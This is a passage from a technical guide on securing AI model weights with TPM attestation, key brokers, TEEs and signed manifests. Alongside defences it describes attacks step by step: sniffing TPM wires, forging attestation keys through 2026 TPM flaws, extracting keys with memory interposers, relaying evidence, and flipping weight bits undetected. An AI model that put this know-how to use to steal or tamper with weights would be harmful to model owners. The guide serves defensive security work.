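| Firmware | The processor's maker, and the other code in the processor's security component | Bugs and induced faults in that component |
| Virtual | The cloud provider's software and administrators | Control of the host machine |

A company that rents its servers can use virtual TPMs to catch changes made by its own engineers. They are unreliable for detecting changes made by the provider, because whoever controls the host can usually alter the virtual TPM's memory or copy its keys. A company that fears an attack by a state should prefer physical TPMs in a building it controls, but both kinds of physical TPM have failed in laboratory attacks.

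### Reading keys off the wires of a discrete TPM

When a discrete TPM unseals a secret, it sends the secret to the processor over wires on the main board. Nurmi, who published a tool for reading this traffic, notes that it is not encrypted by default. An attacker with physical access can start the server normally and record the traffic. The PCRs don't prevent this, because the server is running its approved software and the TPM therefore releases the secret.

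The equipment is cheap because the connection is slow. SCRT's *TPM sniffing* (2021) gives a typical clock rate of about 25 MHz. In Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019), a board costing about NZ$40 was enough to recover keys for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, from both TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0 chips. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 seconds* (2024) covers a faster attack that used a Raspberry Pi Pico, a very cheap small computer, on a ten-year-old ThinkPad whose board had convenient contacts for an unused connector. The attacker still had to take or copy the drive.

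Newer machines are vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* reports the same weakness on a Lenovo X1 Carbon Gen 11. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) demonstrates the attack on an older Dell laptop, which NVISO chose because current Dell and HP business laptops use discrete TPMs in much the same way.

All of these were laptops, which a thief can take away. A server in a locked room is harder to reach, but many servers have their TPM on a small plug-in module whose connector makes the wires easy to find. In the example, an attacker who listened on those wires while a server started could learn its disk key or HSM login. The attestation key would stay safe because it never crosses the wires.

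An attacker who can change the traffic to the TPM, as well as listen to it, can replace the hash of a malicious boot loader with the approved one. The PCRs then hold the approved values, and the quote falsely shows that the approved boot loader ran. An attacker can also reset the TPM without restarting the computer, which sets the PCRs to zero and lets malicious software extend them with the approved values. The Trusted Computing Group's specification forbids such a reset, but in 2018 researchers reset and forged PCRs on some computers by exploiting sleep mode. Serving machines don't need sleep mode, so the operator can switch it off.

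### Extracting keys from inside a TPM

The TPM-FAIL attack, disclosed in 2019, needed no access to the wires. Some TPMs took slightly different amounts of time to make an elliptic-curve signature, depending on a secret number used in the calculation. An attacker who timed many signatures could work out the private key. The flaw affected Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics that had an independent security certificate.

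Recovering a key from the Intel TPM took between 4 and 20 minutes, depending on the attacker's access to the machine. Recovering one from a VPN server over a fast network took about five hours. Both manufacturers released firmware updates. An intruder who recovers an attestation key this way can sign a false quote on any computer.

In 2023, researchers went further with faulTPM, an attack on AMD processors. AMD's firmware TPM runs on a small security processor inside the main one. The researchers briefly lowered that processor's voltage at the right moment, which made it accept firmware signed with their own key. Their firmware then extracted a secret unique to the chip, which let them decrypt everything the TPM had stored, including any sealed secret, whatever its PCR policy.

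The equipment cost under $200, and with practice the attack took two to three hours per machine. Repeating it on the same machine took about 15 minutes. The attack worked on all three systems tested, which had AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. Because the weakness is in the hardware and its permanent start-up code, AMD could not fix existing processors with an update.

The researchers considered a firmware TPM safer for a secret that the TPM releases without a PIN, because their attack is harder than reading the signals on a discrete chip's wires. For most other purposes they preferred a discrete TPM, because they knew of no attack that had extracted everything from one.

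A less serious weakness, with a severity score of 3.8 out of 10, came to light in May 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes how someone physically present could extract the elliptic-curve key that a TPM uses to agree on shared secrets.

### The August 2026 flaws

The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code that many manufacturers use in their TPMs. On 11 August 2026 it disclosed two flaws, both found by Intel researchers, in every version of the code up to v184, which dates from 2025. An attacker can use either one to get a certificate for a false attestation key.

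Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM's commands, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026). This requirement offers limited reassurance, because an intruder with administrator rights has that access, and a main purpose of asking for a quote is to expose such an intruder's changes.

Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes the first flaw, CVE-2026-6726. A TPM uses the same area of memory for keys and for hash calculations in progress, and the reference code did not clear a slot before reusing it. The attack works like this:

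1. The intruder creates a key pair in ordinary software and loads only the public half into the TPM.
2. The intruder removes it again, but the key's name stays behind in the slot.
3. The intruder starts a hash calculation, which the TPM puts in the same slot.
4. The intruder asks the TPM to answer the certificate authority's challenge for that slot. The TPM reads the leftover name and treats the outside key as its own.

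The authority then certifies a key whose private half is on the intruder's computer. In the toy case, the server's real register could hold 21 while the intruder signs a quote for 76 and attaches the approved log, and all of the verifier's checks would succeed.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-6727, is in how the TPM decrypts messages encrypted to its RSA keys. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to a check on the decrypted message that takes more or less time depending on the contents. An intruder who intercepts an encrypted message can send the TPM many altered versions of it, time the replies and gradually work out the original. If the message is the authority's challenge, the intruder can answer it on behalf of a false key. The same method can reveal private keys encrypted for import into the TPM.

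The Trusted Computing Group scores the flaws 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10 on the current severity scale. Intel (2026) scores the first flaw only 6.8 for its own products because it counts no threat to confidentiality. It does count a threat to integrity, which is what matters to an operator that relies on quotes.

AMD and Intel confirmed that their firmware TPMs are affected. Intel's list for the first flaw includes fifth-generation Xeon processors and several server chipsets. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists the EPYC 4004 and 4005 server processors, but not AMD's larger server chips. As of 12 August, the CERT Coordination Center listed the status of the discrete TPM makers Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics as unknown. It also listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provide virtual TPMs to cloud customers, as unknown. The maintainer of libtpms, an open-source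 library for virtual TPMs, said that normal builds of recent versions are not affected.

### Remedies on the server

An encrypted session protects secrets on the wires. The program sends the TPM a random number encrypted to one of the TPM's keys, and both sides derive a session key from it. The TPM encrypts the secret before returning it. The program has to know the TPM's public key in advance, or an attacker on the wires could substitute another. The program should also use an elliptic-curve key, since CVE-2026-6727 can reveal random numbers encrypted to an RSA key.

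TPM 2.0 supports encrypted sessions, but software has to request them. Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* compared BitLocker with five Linux tools and found that this encryption was not used in practice. The tools may have improved since, so the operator should check. A tester can seal a recognisable pattern with the TPM, record the signals on its wires while the server starts, and search the recording for the pattern.

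A PIN stops a thief from turning the machine on and listening for the secret, because the TPM does not release the secret without the PIN. The TPM also limits guessing. Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes after 32 failures, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 69 days. A TPM broken by faulTPM no longer enforces this limit. BitLocker also uses the PIN in its encryption, so a long passphrase would still protect the disk, but a tool that relies on the TPM alone to check the PIN would leave the disk unprotected.

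PINs suit laptops better than servers, since someone would have to enter one whenever any of the 200 machines restarted. Locked rooms and encrypted sessions are more practical for most operators.

Firmware updates that fix the August 2026 flaws often come through the computer's manufacturer. AMD released its fixes to manufacturers between May and August, and operators receive them as part of a general firmware update. Installing the update will change PCR 0, so the operator should prepare the sealed secrets first. Where the second flaw affected the TPM, the Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends revoking the old attestation keys and issuing new certificates after the update. Otherwise, a false key certified before the update would remain valid.

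### Checks for the verifier and certificate authority

Updating 200 servers takes time, and an intruder may interfere with the update on a compromised one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) therefore describes checks that work even if some TPMs still have the flaws.

To address CVE-2026-6726, the authority should have the TPM certify the attestation key directly instead of relying on the challenge described above. The authority sends the TPM a special key, encrypted to the endorsement key, and the TPM uses the special key to certify the attestation key. The resulting statement contains two identifiers. The "name" is a hash of the attestation key's public description, while the "qualified name" also depends on the keys above it in the TPM's hierarchy. A key from outside the TPM has no keys above it, so its two identifiers are the same. The authority should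 reject any key whose identifiers match or that has an empty identifier.

The simplest fix for CVE-2026-6727 is to stop accepting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones, which most current TPMs have. If that is not possible, the authority can set a deadline. The attack needs about one decryption per bit of the encrypted message, or 2,048 for a common RSA key size. If each decryption takes the TPM 100 milliseconds, the attack takes about 205 seconds, so a 100-second deadline would stop it before it is half finished.

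The authority can also send several challenges at once. A TPM handles one command at a time, so ten challenges would take a genuine server about one second to answer and an attacker about 34 minutes. This works only if the operator knows how fast its TPMs are.

The authority should also check the TPM's firmware version repeatedly, because some TPMs can be rolled back to older firmware. TPMs that support version 184 of the specification can have a key that changes whenever their firmware does, which makes these checks easier.

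Elliptic-curve keys are only a temporary solution because a large enough quantum computer could break them. The Trusted Computing Group announced in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) that version 185 of the TPM specification supports ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys. Operators buying servers they expect to keep into the 2030s should ask when the servers' TPMs will support version 185.

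### Testing with one altered boot component

The operator can test sealing on a spare server by changing one component and nothing else:

1. Seal a throwaway secret under the same policy as the real one. Restart the server unchanged and confirm that the secret opens.
2. Make a copy of the approved kernel file with one harmless change, such as an extra character in its version text. Sign it with the usual Secure Boot key, but do not sign its PCR value.
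3. Restart with the altered kernel. Secure Boot should allow it to start, and unsealing should fail.
4. Compare the PCRs with those from the first start. PCR 11 should be different, and usually PCR 4, while PCR 0 and PCR 7 should be the same.
5. Restore the original kernel, restart, and confirm that the secret opens again.

If the secret unseals in step 3, the policy may cover only PCR 7, which stays the same because the operator signed both kernels with one key. Turning off Secure Boot to run an unsigned kernel would make the test unreliable, because that alone changes PCR 7, and unsealing could fail even if the policy didn't cover the kernel.

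The tester should also request a quote while the altered kernel is running. The signature should be valid and the replayed log should match, but the verifier should reject the server because the kernel's hash is not on the approved list. The tester can then answer a new request with a saved quote from the first start, which the verifier should reject because it contains an old random number.

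## Releasing the model key only to approved servers

The operator puts a small service, usually called a key broker, in front of the HSM. The broker has the only login that can unwrap data keys, and it uses that login for a server only after checking the server's TPM evidence. The 200 serving machines then need no HSM login of their own, so an intruder cannot steal one from them.

### The exchange, message by message

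RFC 9334, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2023, names the parties to such a check. The attester is the server that has to prove its state. A verifier judges the evidence, and a relying party (here the key broker) acts on the result. The chip's maker is an endorser, because it vouches for the hardware with certificates. The reference value provider, which in the example is the team that builds the server software, supplies the list of approved measurements.

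When a server starts, the exchange goes like this:

1. The server tells the broker which model release it wants to load.
2. The broker replies with a challenge, a random 32-byte number that it will accept only once and only within the next minute.
3. The server generates a new key pair. It hashes the public key together with the challenge, and its TPM signs that hash along with the PCR values.
4. The server sends the broker this evidence, its event log, the public key and the 28 wrapped data keys.
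5. The broker passes the evidence to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, and looks up whether anyone has revoked them. It recomputes the hash from the challenge and the public key, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The verifier returns a signed result. The broker then applies the operator's own rules, for example that this machine is one of the 200 and may load this release.
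7. The broker has the HSM unwrap the 28 data keys, encrypts them to the server's public key and sends them.
8. The server decrypts the data keys with its private key, loads the model and erases both.

If any check fails, the server gets no key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles for running models in TEEs, describes almost the same exchange.

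During step 7, the broker briefly holds the data keys unencrypted in memory. An intruder on the broker could collect the keys to the whole model without breaking into a serving machine, so the broker should run on a locked-down machine that runs nothing else. If the HSM can run its owner's code, the operator could move the checks and the re-encryption inside it. The operator also needs at least two brokers, because servers can't load the model when no broker is available.

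The verifier also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the chip maker's revocation list. If it refuses every request, servers that restart during a network fault cannot get the model key. If it ignores the list, an attacker who can block the connection can use a revoked chip. Accepting a saved copy of the list for up to a day is a reasonable compromise.

### Binding the evidence to the receiving key

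The challenge prevents replay, as it does for an ordinary quote, but it doesn't prevent relaying. Suppose an intruder controls server 17, which runs altered software, and can send messages to server 18, which runs the approved software. Server 17 asks the broker for the keys, receives a challenge and forwards it to server 18. Server 18 returns fresh, accurate evidence about itself, which server 17 passes to the broker. If the broker replies to whoever sent the evidence, server 17 gets all 28 data keys.

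Including the public key in the signed hash prevents this. If server 17 substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches. If it leaves server 18's public key in place, the broker encrypts the data keys with it, and server 17 cannot decrypt them.

This works only if server 18 computes the hash itself. In an ordinary quote, a server signs whatever number the verifier sends. An intruder could therefore send server 18 the hash of server 17's key, disguised as a routine challenge, and get it signed. The operator can prevent this by using one attestation key for routine quotes and another for key release.

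Other ways of binding evidence have failed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which ties the evidence to an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of doing this, and none stopped a relay attack in which a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. SC Media traces the flaw to a protocol that checks what software a server runs but not where the server is. The broker in the example can also check which machine it is dealing with, because it has a list of the 200 machines and their attestation keys.

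### What a TPM check leaves exposed

If the server's evidence comes only from a TPM, an administrator can still log in after startup through an approved remote-login program and read the weights in memory. Every later quote will contain the same measurements as before.

The operator can reduce this exposure without new hardware by building the approved image with no remote login, no debugging tools and no way to install software. Linux can check every block of a disk image against a single hash. If the measured start-up options include that hash, the quote covers the whole image and proves that these programs are absent. To investigate a fault, engineers then have to restart the machine with a different image, which does not get the key.

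This may be the most valuable change in the design for the first company, which worries mainly about its own staff. It does not stop an intruder who exploits a bug in the serving program, a cloud administrator who controls the host running a virtual machine, or someone who reads the memory chips directly.

### TEEs on processors and accelerators

A TEE helps keep out the cloud administrator and signs evidence about what the virtual machine started. The leading versions, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both leave 64 bytes in the signed evidence for the requester's own data, which is enough for the hash in step 3. The key that encrypts a TEE's memory disappears when the machine restarts, so Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* recommends key release for supplying secrets that must outlast a restart.

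Most of the 140 GB is in the accelerators while the model runs, so the isolation has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several arrangements:

- The accelerator has its own TEE and receives the data keys directly. The main processor only forwards data that it cannot read, so it needs no TEE.
- The processor's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator's TEE. A flaw in either one can expose the model.
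- The accelerator has no TEE, and the hardware lets only the processor's TEE use it. The weights cross the connection unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

Nvidia's H100 accelerator uses the second arrangement, so the broker needs evidence about both chips. Intel's verification service checks the evidence from the processor and forwards the accelerator's evidence to a service run by Nvidia. The broker must also confirm that both chips are in the same machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the processor's part of the check and then passed the Nvidia part with evidence from a different computer.

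An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so each server in the example needs at least two. The link between them also needs protection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave it outside the scope of their paper.

Confidential computing slows models only modestly. In a 2024 benchmark, Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured slowdowns below about 7 percent for most language-model queries on single H100-class accelerators, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data between the processor and the accelerator. Large models do more calculation for each byte they transfer, so encryption slows them less. Phala did not test splitting a model across accelerators, which adds traffic.

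Loading the model slows down more. Nvidia has put the H100's encrypted connection at roughly 4 GB per second. At that speed, loading 140 GB takes about 35 seconds, which is still less than the roughly two minutes the download takes.

### Using a cloud provider's key release

AWS's key management service can act as the broker. The customer sets a policy on the wrapping key that allows decryption only when the request includes evidence of a particular software image. The program runs in an isolated environment called a Nitro Enclave and sends its evidence with the request. The service returns the data key encrypted to the public key in that evidence and leaves the usual plaintext key field empty. A Nitro Enclave cannot use a GPU, so it is unsuitable for the example model. In 2025, however, AWS introduced similar evidence for whole virtual machines, including ones with GPUs.

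Anyone who can edit such a policy can decrypt the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the customer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and adds a rule that lets the attacker decrypt them. This attack doesn't involve a TEE, so a TEE can't prevent it. The operator should require two people to approve any policy change and set up an alert for every change.

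A model owner who does not trust the cloud account can run the broker on its own machine. The owner then has to write or adopt software that checks evidence correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering task. A third choice is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves isolated memory. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would lose its key if it stopped running.

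Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this third choice for models at SL4 and SL5. Their paper came out in June 2025, before researchers showed how cheaply someone with physical access can get keys out of a server TEE. Unlike a server processor, a good HSM erases its keys when someone opens it, so it now looks safer to keep the wrapping key in an HSM and use a TEE only for the broker's checks.

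If the operator replaces a server image because of a security flaw but leaves the old image's hash on the approved list, an attacker can start the old image, use its valid evidence to get the data keys, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The operator should remove the old hash as soon as the last server has moved to the new image. The policy should also refuse any TEE in debug mode, since the host can read its memory.

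An approved hash is only as trustworthy as the review of the program it identifies. If the serving program has a function that exports the weights, approving the program's hash approves that function too. Reviewers also need to know that the program was compiled from the source code they read. The surest way is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same code separately and get identical files.

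### Models on customers' hardware

Key release matters most when the model's owner does not run the servers. Suppose the operator licenses the example model to a hospital that insists on running it on site. The hospital's administrators control the software, the network and the room. A contract forbids them from copying the weights, but no physical barrier prevents them from doing so.

Microsoft's September 2026 post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends two checks before releasing weights or keys to a customer-owned site. Attestation establishes whether the machine and its software are acceptable. Provenance, which is signed evidence of where a file came from and how it was built, establishes whether the model and its supporting files are acceptable. The operator needs both because an approved server can still load a poisoned file, and provenance would not reveal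 that a server loading genuine files was compromised.

Microsoft treats each key release as a lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The post does not include a suggested length for the lease. A 24-hour lease could let a machine keep running the model for almost a day after the owner withdraws its approval, but with a 10-minute lease, a short network fault could stop a hospital's model in the middle of a shift.

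Some sites have no connection, so they cannot receive revocations. Microsoft wants them to verify evidence locally and to postpone risky operations if the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that working offline can delay patches and oversight. The hospital controls any verifier in its own building, so the model's owner would have to put the verifier in an HSM or a TEE.

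In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for such arrangements. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements of the software that may unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the broker must decide beforehand which manifest it trusts. Otherwise, a customer could send its own manifest with valid signatures from the wrong people.

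The exchange is much like the eight steps above, with GPU evidence where the policy requires it. The server must then renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop answering and wipe the key. This depends on the approved software working correctly and on a clock that the customer cannot turn back. Siddique notes that the reference code cannot by itself prove that the key is gone from memory. A customer who has already copied the weights can keep using them after the permission lapses.

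Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that all 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but that they use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The quick-start example runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, which did not involve a TEE, the broker released that key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, so the policy logic works in that case.

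OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Those runs are better evidence, but a buyer should repeat the exchange on the machines it plans to use. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

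Researchers have extracted such keys with cheap devices called interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a server's memory module and its socket. The attacks work because server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same bytes, and have no way to check whether the bytes they read back are the latest ones. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger protections of its earlier PC version to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

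| Attack | Cost of parts | Memory type | What the interposer does | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Access to memory protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Listens | An attestation key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Listens | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; a signing key from a program under SEV-SNP |
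| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Discards writes | Forged evidence and readable memory on Intel TDX |

SGX, Intel's older TEE, isolates a single program. SecurityWeek gives the $50 figure for Battering RAM. The move to DDR5, the memory in current servers, blocked Battering RAM's method, but attacks continued.

In the TEE.fail attack, an attacker observes a processor as it creates an elliptic-curve signature. The signature uses a secret one-time number k, which the program processes a few bits at a time, reading a table entry for each group of bits. Identical data gives identical encrypted bytes, so an attacker who has recorded the encrypted form of each entry can tell which one the program reads. Each read reveals one group of bits, so with 4-bit groups, 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit k.

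Knowing k for one signature is enough to find the private key d. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant of the curve, then

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r mod n.

With toy values of n = 23, h = 9, r = 5, s = 19 and k = 7, the bracket is 19 × 7 − 9 = 124, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The private key is 11, because 5 × 11 = 55 also leaves a remainder of 9.

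Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign evidence for software running without protection. They built the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

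An attacker could buy a processor of the same type as the operator's, extract its key at home and sign evidence that a laptop is an approved server. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor would then send that laptop the data keys. Accepting only the 200 processors on the broker's list prevents this, which makes the list one of the cheapest and most useful protections in the design.

### DDRop

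The DDRop attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, prevents writes to memory and extracts no key. Its interposer causes an error in a write command and then blocks the resulting alert. The memory module discards the command, and the processor gets no signal that the old data is still there. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses this on the tables that control which memory a TDX virtual machine may use. When Intel's firmware tries to fill a new table with empty entries, the interposer drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared.

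The attacker can then run their own virtual machine, with any backdoor, and replace the record of its startup software with the record from an approved virtual machine. The processor signs the false record. In the example, an attacker with access to one of the 200 listed servers could pass every check in step 5 and receive all 28 data keys.

On systems in TDX's default mode, the researchers could also read another virtual machine's memory by switching it into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, and they could restore the original data afterward so the victim noticed nothing. TDX's stronger optional mode prevents this switch but not the forged record. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, though the researchers achieved the full takeover on TDX.

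The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install it, or someone who handles the server during delivery, or an authority with the legal power to demand access. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks out of scope for their TEEs. Intel (2025) repeated this position after TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* covers attacks, such as Battering RAM, that make two addresses refer to the same memory, and announces no plans for mitigations.

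The makers published these limits in advance, and the limits are acceptable when the person relying on a TEE trusts the building it is in. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because someone needs physical access to install the interposer, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they guard. A TEE still gives the second company, which runs the model in its own building, a useful barrier in addition to locked doors, cameras and inspections of the memory sockets.

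The hospital is the hardest case because the customer owns the building. The parts for DDRop cost $159, and its designs are public. A hospital has little reason to attempt the attack and a lot to lose if caught, but a customer in the AI business might decide differently. The model's owner should either send customers only models whose theft it could survive or insist on guarding the machines itself.

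### Attacks without physical access

Some recent attacks on AMD's TEE need only software, so restricting physical access to the servers doesn't prevent them. In *Mior* (2026), a malicious host reroutes messages inside the processor during start-up, leaving memory protections uninitialised. The host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid evidence. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

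*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive the keys that sign their evidence. These keys differ for each firmware version, but an attacker with the secret can derive the key for a patched version and use it to sign false evidence that an unpatched machine is up to date.

An operator that rents its servers should therefore ask which processors it will get and which of these flaws the provider has fixed. The verifier should require the fixed firmware version. On processors like Milan, an attacker may already have the secret, so the version number in the evidence no longer proves much, and the operator should move the model to newer processors.

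### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would protect model weights the way an HSM protects keys. It would combine storage, accelerators and tamper sensors in one sealed device that accepts a prompt and returns an answer, with no command for reading the weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked it eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing.

This design would prevent most of the attacks in this section. A server administrator would see only prompts and answers. The memory would be inside the casing, so nobody could fit an interposer without triggering the sensors. An owner could even send a module to the hospital.

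Such a module would be hard to build, though. For the example model, it would need more than 2,000 times the memory of the largest HSM described earlier. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the casing would need coolant pipes or a lot of metal to carry heat out, and any opening could give an attacker a way in. Technicians could not replace a faulty memory chip without destroying the contents. A false alarm would disable a device worth tens of thousands of dollars or more until someone reloaded it. Customers would have few ways to inspect the inside, so they would have to trust the manufacturer, much as HSM buyers do now. Someone could also still copy the model through queries.

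### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes putting the sealed boundary around a building instead of a device. The centres would run trained models and aim for SL5. Their designers would divide the system into strictly separated parts, leave out every unnecessary feature, and use mathematical proofs to check the protocols between the parts.

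The parts would communicate through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A common kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who sent a malicious prompt through the incoming link could not use that link to send anything out.

Answers still have to leave by another link, and an attacker could hide weights in them. In about two days, the example's 200 servers send customers as much data as the whole model contains. A small centre with 10 such servers would take about 40 days, which gives guards and software much longer to notice the hidden weights.

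The main argument for RAND's design is that it needs no new kind of chip. RAND says builders can start now with proven technologies, while a secure weight module is still a research goal. But it also recommends detailed design and prototyping first, so the cost and performance of a complete centre are unknown.

These centres run fixed software, limit connections and admit few people. RAND accepts that this makes them unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The second company could put its most sensitive model in such a centre for a few government customers, but it would have to run its public service elsewhere. The best protection it can buy for that service today is attested key release in a guarded building.

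### Testing key release

The operator should run these tests on real servers, using a test model with its own wrapping key. Before each test, the tester confirms that an approved server gets its keys and that the HSM logs 28 unwraps. Without this check, a broker that refuses every server would pass every test.

To test an unapproved image, the tester starts a server with the altered but signed kernel from the sealing test. The broker should refuse to release the key and give the unknown measurement as the reason, and the HSM should log no unwraps. The tester then starts an old image that the operator has withdrawn, which should fail in the same way.

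To check that the broker rejects an old quote, the tester records all the messages of a successful start and resends the same evidence. The broker should reject the evidence when it answers a new challenge. It should also reject a second answer to the original challenge, even within the same minute, because each challenge should be accepted only once.

The relay test needs an approved server and a server with altered software. The altered server asks the broker for the keys and forwards the broker's challenge to the approved server. The tester first leaves the approved server's public key in the reply, and the altered server should receive data keys that it cannot decrypt. The tester then substitutes the altered server's public key, and the broker should refuse to release the keys. Finally, the tester sends the approved server a routine quote request containing the hash of the altered server's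 key. If the approved server returns a signature, the broker should not accept it for key release.

To test revocation, the tester removes a healthy server from the list of 200 and restarts it. Its software is still approved, so only its removal from the list can prevent it from getting the key. If the operator uses leases, the tester also revokes a server that is already running and times how long it keeps answering. With a one-hour lease, a server still answering after 61 minutes has failed. The tester should repeat this with the server's network cable unplugged, since an intruder could unplug it.

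## Signing models and datasets so that changes are detected

An approved server with the right data keys can still load the wrong weights. The key broker checks the server's software, but the model arrives separately, as files that someone may have altered in storage. To detect changes, the operator signs a list of the files' hashes when it approves a release, and every server checks the files against the signed list before running the model.

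### The procedure

The operator prepares each release once:

1. A program computes the SHA-256 hash of every file the server will read. In the example, these are the 28 shards, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model works with.
2. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, together with the model's name and release number.
3. A second person repeats this on another machine and checks that the two manifests match.
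4. The HSM signs the manifest with a private key that never leaves it.
5. The operator stores the manifest and signature next to the encrypted shards, and builds the matching public key into the approved server image.

When a server starts, it checks the signature and confirms that the manifest names the release it should load. It then decrypts each shard, hashes the result and compares the hash with the manifest. It refuses to load the model if a hash differs, a listed file is missing, or an unlisted file is present.

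The small files need as much protection as the weights. If an intruder swapped the tokenizer's entries for "allow" and "deny", the model would misread those words in every prompt, even if the weights were unchanged.

The server should finish these checks before it loads any model file. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) mentions files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote access this way. The server should also hash the copy in memory that it is about to use, because if it hashes the file on disk and then reads it again, an intruder can swap the file in between.

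Replacing the public key does not help an intruder, because the key is part of the measured server image. A different key changes the server's quote, and the broker then withholds the data keys.

### Why encryption alone does not detect changes

Suppose the operator had encrypted the shards with AES-GCM's stream but without its tags, so that an encrypted shard is C = W ⊕ S, where W is the weights and S the stream. An intruder who can write to storage replaces C with C ⊕ F, where F has a 1 for each bit they want to flip. The server then computes

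(C ⊕ F) ⊕ S = W ⊕ F.

The intruder has changed the weights without knowing the key, and decryption reports no error.

Changing one bit in a model's weights can do a lot of damage. A common 16-bit number format has a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and stores 0.5 as 0 01110 0000000000. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 0 11110 0000000000, which is 32,768. An intruder doesn't need to know the weight's value to do this, because most weights lie between −2 and 2, where that bit is 0, and the layout of a model file is often public.

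Full-disk encryption usually has no authentication tags either. In XTS, its most common mode, a change to the encrypted data scrambles a 16-byte block, which holds eight 16-bit weights. The server then loads the scrambled weights without any warning.

AES-GCM tags detect both kinds of change, but they do not replace the signature, because any machine that can check a tag has the data key and can therefore create valid tags. If a serving machine is allowed to write to storage, an intruder on it could alter a shard, re-encrypt it with the same data key and upload it. The other 199 machines would accept the tag but reject the shard when they compared it with the manifest. The intruder could not sign a new manifest, because no serving machine has the private key.

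### The OpenSSF model-signing tools

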